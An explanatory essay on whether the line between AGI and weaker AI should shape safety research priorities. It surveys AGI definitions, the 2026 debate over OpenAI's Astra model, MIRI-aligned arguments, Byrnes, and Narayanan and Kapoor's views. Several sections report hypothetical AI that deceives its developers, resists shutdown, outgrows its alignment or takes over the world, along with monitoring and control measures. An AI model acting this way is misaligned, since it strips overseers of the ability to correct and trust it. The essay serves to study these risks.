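# Does the boundary between AGI and weaker AI matter for choosing safety research?

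## What "AGI" means and how a research plan could depend on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. AI safety research studies how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Some people who plan this research see a boundary between AGI and all weaker systems, and they judge a project by whether its results will still hold for AGI. Others think the boundary is no use to researchers. Research groups have to choose projects now, although experts disagree on whether AGI already exists, is near, or is even a coherent idea.

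Narrow AI and general-purpose AI are easier to define than AGI. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or, in the case of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, playing Go. General-purpose AI can do a wide range of tasks, or people can adapt it to do them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the most familiar example. A system can be general-purpose without equalling a human at any task. The term "AGI" adds a comparison with humans, and most of the difficulty in defining it comes from that comparison, because people have to decide which humans and which tasks to consider, and what counts as matching.

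### What the definitions measure

METR's *AGI*, an overview of definitions from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and that an army or a factory could use almost anywhere it would otherwise need human intelligence. The researchers who later adopted the term used it more as a name to rally around. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes a small community that persisted through the lean years of the 1990s, when scientists could lose their reputations for talking about building thinking machines. One of them, Ben Goertzel, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" on the way to something higher.

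OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so a system has to be broadly capable and work without a person directing each step. METR sets a stricter standard for its own purposes, requiring the AI to do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including difficult projects lasting months. Other economic definitions use results instead of ability, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in the world economy. These results are easy to check, but they can be poor evidence of intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent.

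*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead grades systems on two scales, breadth and performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the performance scale. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The grades apply to both narrow and general systems, so AlphaGo is a Virtuoso narrow AI, while the chatbots of 2024 were only Emerging AGI. A system does not need physical skills to count as general, but it does need some skills of self-management, such as learning new tasks or knowing when to ask a person for clarification.

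Under this scheme, whether a system is AGI depends on which level is meant, which is arguably the scheme's main virtue. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that it still treats breadth as either narrow or general, and they propose five degrees instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses how well families of AGI definitions settle claims, adds that the scheme should specify more fully how human percentiles correspond to levels, and that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to the company that wrote the scheme.

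Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a number. They define AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they borrow their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built up from about a century of statistical work on ability tests. The list has ten parts:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
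- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each part counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The paper scores no later model, though its tasks are designed so that anyone can grade a system by hand.

The breakdown is more informative than the totals. GPT-5 earned the full 10% in mathematics and in reading and writing, but it scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-4 had. None of the 30-point difference between the two models came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. This unevenness, which people in the field call jaggedness, makes a single total hard to use. The authors note that a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to retain anything it learns. They recommend reporting the whole profile, and they concede that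 weighting the abilities equally is one choice among many. Google DeepMind has since moved in a similar direction. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), its follow-up to the 2023 levels, starts from a taxonomy of the human mental abilities that an AGI should match.

Another group of definitions concerns how a system acquires its abilities. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than today's models and would learn much better from what it read. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, tests a measurable version of this idea, which is how efficiently a system picks up skills in unfamiliar settings. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) bases its formal account of progress on the most abstract measure in use, the Legg-Hutter score. This is an agent's expected performance across all computable tasks,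 or some other very broad set. Nobody can compute the score in full. It is also continuous, and its mathematical definition doesn't specify a value at which AGI begins, so anyone who wants a threshold has to choose one.

### One model, several verdicts

In September 2026 these differences became a public dispute. OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by welcoming reporters to the AGI era. His claim was less clear than the headlines suggested. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had built AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had depended on it) and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Hindustan Times' *GPT-6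 Astra* reports that he did say he believed Astra met the bar, but also that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" only days earlier. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it had not come. The model that crosses most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself, or the one after.

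Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition.

The AGI Society, a body of researchers with its own conference and journal, answered both men on September 10. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. It then compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game onwards. It does not credit Astra with OpenAI's proposed proof of a famous problem about fluid flow, announced the same month, because that came from a different and stronger internal model. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the Society concluded that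 the published evidence does not yet support the claim. That is weaker than saying Astra is not AGI, since nobody has comparable results for several of the proposed tests.

Others did give verdicts, but they disagree. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, counts Astra as an early AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools, although Forrester's analysts grant that the learning they saw lasted only for a session and that the collaboration was unreliable. Marcus applied a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, on which success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. By his count, reported in BusinessToday's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Astra manages one or two. Forrester objects that several of the ten look more like superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's.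 It also notes that Marcus had already put his name to another definition, as a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. Astra has no published score on that definition, but learning that vanishes with the session would probably lower its score for long-term memory.

The charter's definition gives another answer. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, in Business Standard, judges that Astra comes closer to meeting the autonomy condition than any earlier OpenAI model. But Astra scored 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. This is at best suggestive evidence that it doesn't outperform people at most valuable work, because the test isn't a representative sample of the economy. By the most generous standard, AGI already existed in 2023, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared that it had arrived because language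 models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

Some of this dispute was about test conditions, since Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC Prize's latest benchmark depending on the software around the model. More measurement could settle that part but not the rest, because people who accepted the same results still disagreed about which ones mattered. The policy researcher Helen Toner would drop the term "AGI" for similar reasons. A research group has to say which definition of AGI it is using before it can determine whether Astra meets it.

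### A level, an algorithm or a danger

Much of the confusion comes from using "AGI" to mean a level of ability, a kind of algorithm, and a capacity to cause certain harms. A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting all three.

The charter, the DeepMind levels and the Hendrycks score all describe a level of ability without specifying what goes on inside the system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that *Levels of AGI* left this out deliberately, on the view that a system's abilities matter rather than the process behind them. Brockman takes the same view. He considers it a detail whether a system is a transformer (the network design behind current language models) or something else, and whether it keeps its memories in its parameters or in a written scratchpad.

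How a system learned may matter to someone who has to make it safe. Two systems with equal scores could have learned in quite different ways, and a technique for inspecting one might be useless on the other. Developers could also scale up a single algorithm past any given level of ability without changing its kind. So a researcher who says that today's methods will fail on AGI may be making either of two predictions, which need separate evidence: that the methods will fail on any sufficiently able system, or that they will fail on whatever algorithm replaces the present one.

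An AI can also be dangerous without being AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several strategically important types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, another could run sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and another could do all of AI research without human help. None of these has to match a well-educated adult in every kind of ability. OpenAI's president was calling AGI a spiritual concept when the company formally placed its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its safety framework, which means roughly that Astra can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself. OpenAI restricted the most dangerous of these capabilities to a small group of vetted users without having settled whether Astra was AGI.

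### When the line would change a plan

The boundary between AGI and weaker AI matters to a research group's plan only if the group would rank its projects differently depending on which side a system falls. That system is the one the research is meant to make safer, and it may not exist yet.

Suppose a group is choosing between projects P and Q. Using invented numbers, P is worth 6 if the system turns out to be below the line and 2 if it is above, while Q is worth 4 below and 8 above. The line matters here because the better project depends on which side of it the system falls. The group can still choose without being certain of the side. Let *b* be P's lead below the line (here 2), *a* be Q's lead above it (here 6), and *p* be the probability that the system is above the line. Q has the higher expected value whenever *p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*, which simplifies to *p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).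 In this case that means any probability over 25%.

If P is instead worth 6 below the line and 60 above it, and Q is worth 4 and 40, crossing the line makes both projects ten times as valuable, but P is still worth more on either side. AGI could therefore be the most consequential technology in history without affecting which of the two projects a group should fund. It might be a reason to spend more on safety overall, but that is a separate decision.

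The boundary is also useful only if it helps the group choose in a way that more specific facts don't. If Q becomes a better choice than P because the system can break out of the computer that confines it, then the group needs to know whether the system can break out. Once the group knows that, learning that the system is also "AGI" may add nothing.

A group can apply the test to three choices. The first is which problems to study. It might work on specification gaming, where a system scores well on its stated objective in a way the designers did not intend, and which researchers can already observe. Or it might work on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check unaided, which presumably becomes more pressing as systems become more capable than their supervisors. The second choice is which systems to experiment on. Current models are available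 and easy to study, but if findings from them don't hold beyond the AGI boundary, a group might do better with theory, or with models built to imitate the stronger systems it expects. The third choice is when to do the work. Work done now has years to spread and improve, while later work can use better tools and the real systems, provided there is enough time between their arrival and when someone needs the answer.

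## The view that the AGI line decides which research is useful

Some researchers, the best known being Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect most of today's safety work to stop being useful once AGI exists. Their main concern is alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Thane Ruthenis's *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) gives the most explicit argument for a sharp line between AGI and weaker AI. Ruthenis shares Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts about present methods but warns that they disagree with parts of his framing.

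Ruthenis starts from several gloomy beliefs that tend to go together. One is that developers will get only one attempt at aligning an AGI, and that roughly aligned won't be good enough. Another is that nobody will be able to remove an AGI's capacity for deception without damaging its engineering ability. A third is that AI assistants too weak to be dangerous will also be too weak to make progress on alignment. He thinks these all come from a further belief that general intelligence is binary. On this view, a system either has it or doesn't, and a system that has it works differently from every system that doesn't.

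### General intelligence as a binary property

Ruthenis offers two analogies to make this sound less odd. The first is Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, and a system that falls just short can't, so a property that is either present or absent makes a large difference in ability. The second is probability theory. A few reasonable requirements for reasoning under uncertainty determine its axioms, and a reasoner who departs from them goes badly wrong. Some abilities, then, may have only one correct design. Neither analogy shows that intelligence is like this, and Ruthenis uses them only to establish that such things exist.

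Ruthenis bases his argument about intelligence itself on what people can do. A person can think of a mass of traders as a market, or a series of chess moves as a strategy, and then reason about the market or strategy, which follows different rules from its parts. He thinks humans could model anything this way, given pen and paper for whatever doesn't fit in their heads. He also thinks any capable agent would need the same ability, because the world is too big to fit into its mind in full detail and it can't know in advance which abstractions it will need.

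When questioned in the comments, he defined general intelligence more precisely as a planning algorithm that can immediately use any newly built concept, rather than as Turing-completeness itself. For example, someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe, hears the rules and has an hour to think will easily beat a machine that moves at random. They can see from the rules that the centre square is worth taking, so they don't have to discover good moves by trial and error.

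In 2023 he thought language models worked differently. He pictured a model as a huge tree of modules, covering everything from arithmetic to philosophy, with slots that the prompt fills in. A model can solve an equation containing a nonsense variable name, for example, because it already has a slot for variable names. On this view, training builds the modules and the finished model can't add any, so it has a great deal of what psychologists call crystallised intelligence and no fluid intelligence. He put the chance that GPT-4 was already a weak AGI at under 2%.

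He also holds that general intelligence can't be separated from pursuing goals, because every step of planning needs an objective. That objective can be anything, and it can change. But he thinks an AI that can invent a new field of mathematics also has the abilities needed to invent deception, so there is no safe specialist version of AGI to build instead.

### Why experiments on a weak AGI might mislead

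A sudden change in the mechanism may not be visible from outside. Humans, for example, had modern-sized brains for thousands of years before they started building civilisations. When the general component first forms in an AI, it may have little computing power, run only occasionally, and be overridden by older heuristics when they conflict. So for a while, an AGI could be too weak to overpower anyone. Ruthenis agrees that this would in principle be the ideal time to experiment, but he gives three reasons for thinking developers would waste it.

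One argument is that a weak AGI would still behave mostly like the system it grew out of. The old heuristics would produce nearly all of its behavior, so a technique that controlled only the heuristics would do very well in tests, while one aimed at the general component would seem to bring little benefit for the effort. Developers would therefore keep the first technique. It would then fail when the general component became dominant, and by that time the AI would probably be smarter than people.

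He also worries about what he calls an agency overhang. The language models of 2023 had become very capable with hardly any training in pursuing goals autonomously. If developers then learned how to train models to be agents, the first AGI would start with far more computing power and knowledge than an AGI needs, and it could go from weak to superhuman within a few steps of a single training run. Developers might try to scan the network continuously and stop training as soon as the general component appeared. That would require much better interpretability (methods for working out what happens inside a network) than anyone had, and the AI might already be dangerous when they stopped.

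The remaining reason is that developers might not recognise a weak AGI even when examining it. Ruthenis considers training an AI on everything known up to some date and testing whether it can reproduce later discoveries. If the gap between the date and the discoveries is short, the AI might succeed just by combining known ideas from fields that no single person had mastered. If the gap is long, most humans would fail too, and an AI that passed would be a genius and therefore already a threat. He thinks a suitable gap may exist, but doubts that anyone could identify it. The same ambiguity affects his own evidence from 2023, which was that language models had made no scientific breakthroughs. OpenAI has since announced a proposed proof about fluid flow, and his theory doesn't settle whether a result like that comes from an enormous stock of old modules or from the new kind of algorithm.

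One commenter suggested that, if Ruthenis were right, researchers could remove a whole field, such as complexity theory, from an AI's training data and see whether the AI reinvented it when given the problems that first motivated it. They could also identify the architectural changes that seemed most likely to produce general intelligence, and avoid them. Ruthenis agreed that both ideas were worth pursuing. So even on the binary view, some experiments on current models are useful, as long as they aim to find the line between AGI and weaker AI.

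### The sharp left turn, and the level at which AI becomes dangerous

Soares makes a similar prediction with less theory about what intelligence is. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he expects that some AI will eventually generalise so far beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less by itself. He thinks its alignment won't generalise along with its capabilities, and he calls this the sharp left turn.

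The argument depends on the claim that learning leads an AI towards general competence more reliably than towards its developers' goals. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a system that learns enough of them tends to become generally competent, but it can use that competence to pursue almost any goal. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to feedback, in a passage of *AGI Ruin* that Steven Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but it doesn't correct a goal that merely resembles the intended one in every situation the developers have tried, because nothing goes wrong. Soares adds that growing competence will undermine the safeguards, since an AI that wants anything has a reason to avoid being shut down.

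Soares's main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to pass on their genes, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish to pass on genes. The difference hardly mattered until their descendants became clever enough to invent contraception. Soares also imagines a company, OpenMind, whose AIs learn to let designated characters remove them from video games and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one of its systems takes the left turn and keeps the thinking skills it learned in training but no longer accepts shutdown.

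He therefore said in advance that he wouldn't count a language model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way. A technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his model could change his mind, as could AI passing certain levels of capability without a left turn, though he couldn't specify the levels beforehand. He concedes that, inconveniently, people who doubt his view now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late. His view is consistent, but it would look wrong to a research group until it came true.

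Soares draws the line partly by danger. He describes the crucial property as "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees don't, and he says an AI could acquire it without redesigning itself. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, emphasizes danger even more. He argues that training alone can't align a powerful AGI, because in dangerous domains it will meet problems unlike those it trained on. Developers can correct their mistakes while an AI is too weak for its failures to be catastrophic, but what they learn must still hold when the AI is strong enough that a failure would be final.

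This is why *AGI Ruin* emphasizes the "first critical try". Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But simple solutions can take a long time to find. For decades most neural networks used a mathematical function called the sigmoid, until researchers discovered that a simpler one, the ReLU, worked better. He expects the builders of the first dangerous AI to be relying on methods that, like the sigmoid, have simpler and better alternatives that nobody has found yet.

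*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is about superintelligence. Its argument depends on AIs that could take over the world and reshape it to suit their own goals, so its dividing line is the power to take over, not generality. Ruthenis can call a system AGI while it is still weaker than a person, but that system hasn't yet crossed the book's line.

### Which research these writers favour

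Ruthenis thinks a method is worth developing if it would still work on a mind that can rewrite its own ways of thinking, a test he thinks most current methods fail. An interpretability tool that watches for a known "deception" module would miss a new module that did the same job in a different way. If developers deleted an AI's knowledge of how to harm people, an AGI could work it out again. A strong trained habit of protecting humans would respond only to the kinds of harm the AI had learned to recognise. He thinks scalable oversight faces a dilemma, since AI supervisors below the line couldn't keep up with an AGI, and supervisors above it would need aligning themselves. He has the same objection to automating alignment research. He favours strong interpretability, perhaps built on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goals and agents), because it might let people find the general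 component and align it directly.

In a follow-up to his left-turn essay, Soares reviewed the field's plans one by one and asked whether each would help with the left-turn problem if it succeeded. He wrote most of the survey as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he had probably got some of them wrong. He judged that at least nine approaches either assumed the problem away or tried to avoid facing it.

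Truthful AI, a proposal to build systems that reliably tell the truth, is one of the nine. Soares asks what would keep an AI truthful after the left turn, since nobody knows how to keep one aimed at even a much simpler goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. Another of the nine, eliciting latent knowledge, would train a second system alongside the AI to report what the AI knows, including any thoughts of deceiving people. He expects the AI's concepts to become unreadable to this second system at the worst possible moment. If the second system did keep up, it would be going through its own left turn, and someone would have to keep it honest too. He also doubts Eric Drexler's idea of dividing AI into many narrow services, because either the services would lack the heart of intelligence and not matter much, or one of them would contain an AGI.

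Soares counts about five approaches that address some part of the central problem. Roughly three are theoretical projects that MIRI supports. Another is John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so that humans could learn to recognise an alien mind's concepts. He hesitantly includes interpretability as the last, provided researchers aim to understand the first AGI well enough to redirect it. He thinks ordinary interpretability is worth having but will do little by itself.

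The people Soares criticised defended their work. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman were training image classifiers to notice when a label was ambiguous, such as when the word written on a picture of a face contradicted the expression, and to ask a human which feature mattered. Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares write the survey, compared this to building a safe elevator when the task was to build a safe bridge. Gorman replied that nobody knows when or where superintelligence will appear, so researchers have to reduce the problem to something they can study now. Armstrong said that the experiments had started to produce insights on the question, after years in which philosophy and mathematics had stopped doing so. One of the people behind Truthful AI said in the comments that it had never been an attempt to solve the hard part, but that it might leave society better prepared and bring in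 talented people who would later work on alignment. He preferred to approach the hard part indirectly because he didn't yet understand it well enough to tackle it head-on.

A group could accept the line, agree that ordinary methods do nothing beyond it, and still reasonably spend its money on systems below it if the projects aimed above it probably won't work. A low chance of success shrinks *a*, a project's lead above the line in the previous section's inequality. Soares thought the theoretical work would take about a century at the previous decade's pace. He didn't believe the main hypothesis behind natural abstractions, and he considered interpretability very unlikely to succeed on the scale required. His answer is that the field should make many more attempts, since a hundred fairly independent ones might give good odds even if each is unlikely to succeed. He doesn't argue that high stakes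 justify pursuing a tiny chance of success, and he explicitly rejects that argument elsewhere.

Theoretical research can also do harm. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that smarter-than-human AI is unlikely to go well without a "science of artificial minds", but predicts that such a science will make AI more powerful long before it makes AI safe. Research that passes Ruthenis's test could therefore make AGI arrive sooner.

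### Objections to the binary property

A commenter on Ruthenis's post asked whether humans have general intelligence. If they do, it evidently doesn't let each of them take over the world, so the jump might end at or below human level, and developers could then learn from their mistakes. Ruthenis replied that humans have the algorithm but very limited hardware, and little ability to rewrite their own instincts. He argued that nothing would stop an AI at the same point, and that developers who couldn't see what they had would keep training it. The commenter proposed increasing an AI's resources very slowly. Ruthenis agreed that the core idea could work, but thought even a slightly superhuman AI would be too dangerous to experiment on. His case that developers get only one attempt now depends less on general intelligence being binary than on how closely developers can monitor an AI and how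 fast they choose to proceed.

Another commenter, cfoster0, used the Turing analogy against Ruthenis's view. Turing-completeness is an extremely low threshold, which even computers with a single instruction can meet. Above it, machines improve through more memory and better programs, and there is no further threshold to cross. If general intelligence is similar, simple neural networks might already have had it in 1995. In that case, even if Ruthenis is right that findings don't transfer across the line, this wouldn't affect which experiments to choose today, because today's models would all be past it.

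Ruthenis replied that if such simple networks could use the algorithm, programmers would have discovered it long ago and put it into everything. He thinks it is useful only to a system that already has a rich model of the world and a large stock of heuristics. cfoster0 answered that being past the threshold doesn't make good programs easy to find, and also said that the hand-written AI of earlier decades had succeeded, producing planning algorithms and proof assistants that people no longer call AI.

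They also disagreed about why humans are so far ahead of other animals, a gap that is Ruthenis's best evidence. He notes that humans seem able to understand how any animal thinks. cfoster0 attributes the gap to language and culture, which let people pool what they learn, and believes that many animals already form abstractions and plan with them. Ruthenis says language and culture would have been impossible without the algorithm. Both explanations fit what people observe about animals today, so the human case is weak evidence that AI has a comparable threshold ahead. Ruthenis suggested that they wouldn't get further without mathematical models and experiments.

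A different objection is that, even if universality is binary, nothing dramatic happens when a system acquires it. On this view, the learned heuristics gradually become more complex and general until they form a universal system. Ability grows smoothly through that point, the safety problems stay much the same, and current language models may already be past it. Ruthenis replied that a universal system becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it no longer needs outside signals to adapt to anything new and thinks mainly by building new ideas on top of its own.

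The commenter agreed that this would create a new feedback loop, but pointed out that others already exist. For example, AI helps human researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. The commenter asked why the new loop should be so much stronger. Ruthenis answered that existing data may already contain the evidence for undiscovered laws and technologies, so an AI could find them by thinking, without waiting for experiments. He cited protein folding, where AI found better methods than humans had, though he acknowledged that the systems that did so were narrow. The example supports his claim that old data hold undiscovered knowledge, but it also shows that an AI can extract some of it without being general.

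### Autonomous learning as the line

Byrnes accepts that something like the sharp left turn lies ahead but ties it specifically to the ability to generate ideas, select the good ones, and build on them indefinitely. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics because they can do this. An AI can already do it for chess, where a simulator shows who wins, and for formal proofs, where software checks each step. Mathematicians managed for centuries without such software because they could tell whether an idea made sense, and people use the same judgement in economics, law and philosophy, where no perfect checker exists.

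In early 2025 Byrnes judged that publicly available models lacked the full loop. A model could notice that an idea was wrong, but it could not permanently correct what it knew, the way a person does or a science does when it revises its textbooks. He allowed that models might gain this ability within a year. Quintin Pope, one of the critics he reviews, argues that humans pulled ahead because they began sharing knowledge at high bandwidth, and that no comparable jump is left for language models because they already absorb knowledge that way. Byrnes thinks this argument covers only generating and transmitting ideas, and leaves out selecting them and building on the result.

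He finds evolution a poor analogy for training and uses a story instead. A designer called Ev gives humans a learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, and tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago. She returns in 2025 to find ice cream, birth control and video games. Her humans still have the drives she gave them, but they have invented so many new options that their behaviour no longer fits her plan. An AI that ran the full loop would likewise keep producing situations its developers had never tested. Experience would still correct the AI's false beliefs in those situations, but not its goals.

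Pope and Beren Millidge argue that alignment should generalise *further* than capability, because it is easier to know what people want than to know how to achieve it. For example, someone can firmly oppose making a super-plague without knowing how to make one. Byrnes thinks each side is right about a different situation. If people stay involved at nearly every step, they can say what they want as each new option appears. But their preferences are a much weaker guide if the AI runs the loop alone for long periods and its motives have to persist through every change in how it understands the world. He leans towards pessimism because he expects developers to build AIs that run alone.

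This affects plans to hand safety research over to AI. Byrnes is comfortable with plans that assume AI tools will make human researchers perhaps 50% more productive. Plans that assume a tenfold gain, or no human researchers at all, need AIs that run the full loop, and those are the AIs the research was supposed to make safe beforehand. He also denies that the good behaviour of present models can settle the argument, since they haven't been through the transition. He would bet that the transition will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, which would give researchers a chance to study such systems as they emerged, but he expects people to squander the time.

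## The view that AGI is not a milestone for safety

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI brings no sudden change in what AI systems are like or in how they affect the world. They make this case in *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. If a company declared that it had built AGI, under whatever definition, nobody would learn from this which safety measures to take. Writers who defend a sharp line, by contrast, all expect safety work to change once a system crosses it, though they disagree about what puts a system over the line. Narayanan and Kapoor still list the essay among their foundational ones in *At a glance*, a guide to their writing from September 2026.

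Narayanan told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that he thinks AI could transform the world about as much as electricity did. But he expects this to take decades, because so many things have to go right before a gain in ability has its effects.

The 2025 essay contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project. The explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked, and it soon affected the war and then the world order. Narayanan and Kapoor think no level of AI ability stands out as the one that matters, so nobody could observe the moment AGI was achieved. They also expect little to happen straight away, since companies have to build products, train staff and reorganise first. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), their longer account of this view, gives electricity as an example of this delay.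 Electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners didn't gain much until they redesigned their factories.

The essay was prompted by OpenAI's o3, a model that could search the web and use other software while it reasoned. The economist Tyler Cowen counted it as AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement at best. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a far more competent system built in the same way. It could beat anyone at chess by downloading a chess program, and it would meet some definitions of AGI. It still couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it, and they expect it would fail badly at many real-world tasks. A safety researcher would learn more from these facts than from knowing whether the system counted as AGI.

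### Why they reject every kind of definition

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they refer to a system's impact on the world, its internals, or its behaviour in tests, and find a different fault in each kind.

They have some sympathy for OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by its impact, because an AI that outperformed people at most valuable work would obviously matter. But they object that this definition describes the state of the world, so nobody can test for it in a laboratory. For example, an AI can't replace a medical researcher unless people let it run large experiments on human subjects. They think people shouldn't and won't allow this, however able the AI is. On this definition, people could identify an AGI only in retrospect, after years of adoption, which is too late to help anyone plan safety research beforehand.

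Other definitions ask whether a system understands causes, plans and acquires skills as people do. Researchers can't easily observe this, so they have used behaviour as a proxy, most famously in the Turing test. But developers keep building systems that pass such tests without humanlike internals. AI's abilities are also so uneven that it could transform society long before it resembled a person in every respect. Narayanan and Kapoor set this kind of definition aside because they care about AI's effects rather than its internals for their own sake.

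This conclusion is premature for choosing safety research. Ruthenis and Byrnes both distinguish AGI from weaker AI by how a system works internally, because they think this determines which safety methods will fail. Such a definition may be the one a safety researcher needs, even if it is hard to apply.

Definitions of AGI based on behaviour usually rely on benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that exam success doesn't even predict whether AI will replace professional workers.

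All this is a good reason to distrust an announcement of AGI, but a weaker reason to think that nothing important changes, because a change can be real even if nobody can tell when it happens. Ruthenis expects such a change. The case against the AGI boundary therefore needs another basis, which for safety is mostly the difference between capability and power.

### Capability and power

The AI Snake Oil essay distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power. Capability is the system's own capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, while power is its ability to change the environment, which depends on what people let it do. The essay's example is a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei starts with abilities such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels, then lists things like taking actions on the internet,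 ordering materials and directing experiments, which an AI can do only if someone gives it the necessary access.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they argue that people would lose control only if a very capable AI also gained a great deal of power and then used it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep power from such a system, so they work on alignment, hoping that it will use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor are pessimistic about alignment as the main defence but optimistic about withholding power. If they are right, no level of capability, including AGI, is by itself the point at which people lose control.

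Their optimism comes partly from how companies adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They also point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit had worse safety records and failed. They think businesses will generally have strong reasons not to release poorly controlled AI, and that regulators can add to them.

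But the distinction depends on capability more than it first appears to. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper says that control is much more tractable if AI doesn't become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. The paper predicts that it won't, except in a few areas like chess where human limits are severe. If that prediction fails, human overseers will fall behind at some level of AI ability even with AI assistance, and that level would be worth planning for whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

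### The research that follows

Narayanan and Kapoor's overall strategy is resilience, which means acting now so that society can better deal with unexpected developments later. They prefer this to restricting who can have powerful AI. Restrictions might contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate power in a few companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI for their own ends. They admit that making AI widely available could release a system that nobody can control.

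For oversight, they favour methods between having a person approve every action and letting the AI make all the safety decisions. They reject both extremes, arguing that the first leads people to approve actions without real scrutiny or makes the company lose to a less careful competitor, while the second makes safety depend entirely on alignment. Developers can instead audit a system before and during its use, monitor it and call in a person when it behaves unexpectedly, or build automatic circuit breakers. Developers can also make the system's actions reversible and give it only the access it needs for its task, which security engineers call least privilege. Research could improve all of these methods, for example by training systems to recognise when to refer a decision to a person, or by using simpler and more reliable AIs to monitor more capable ones.

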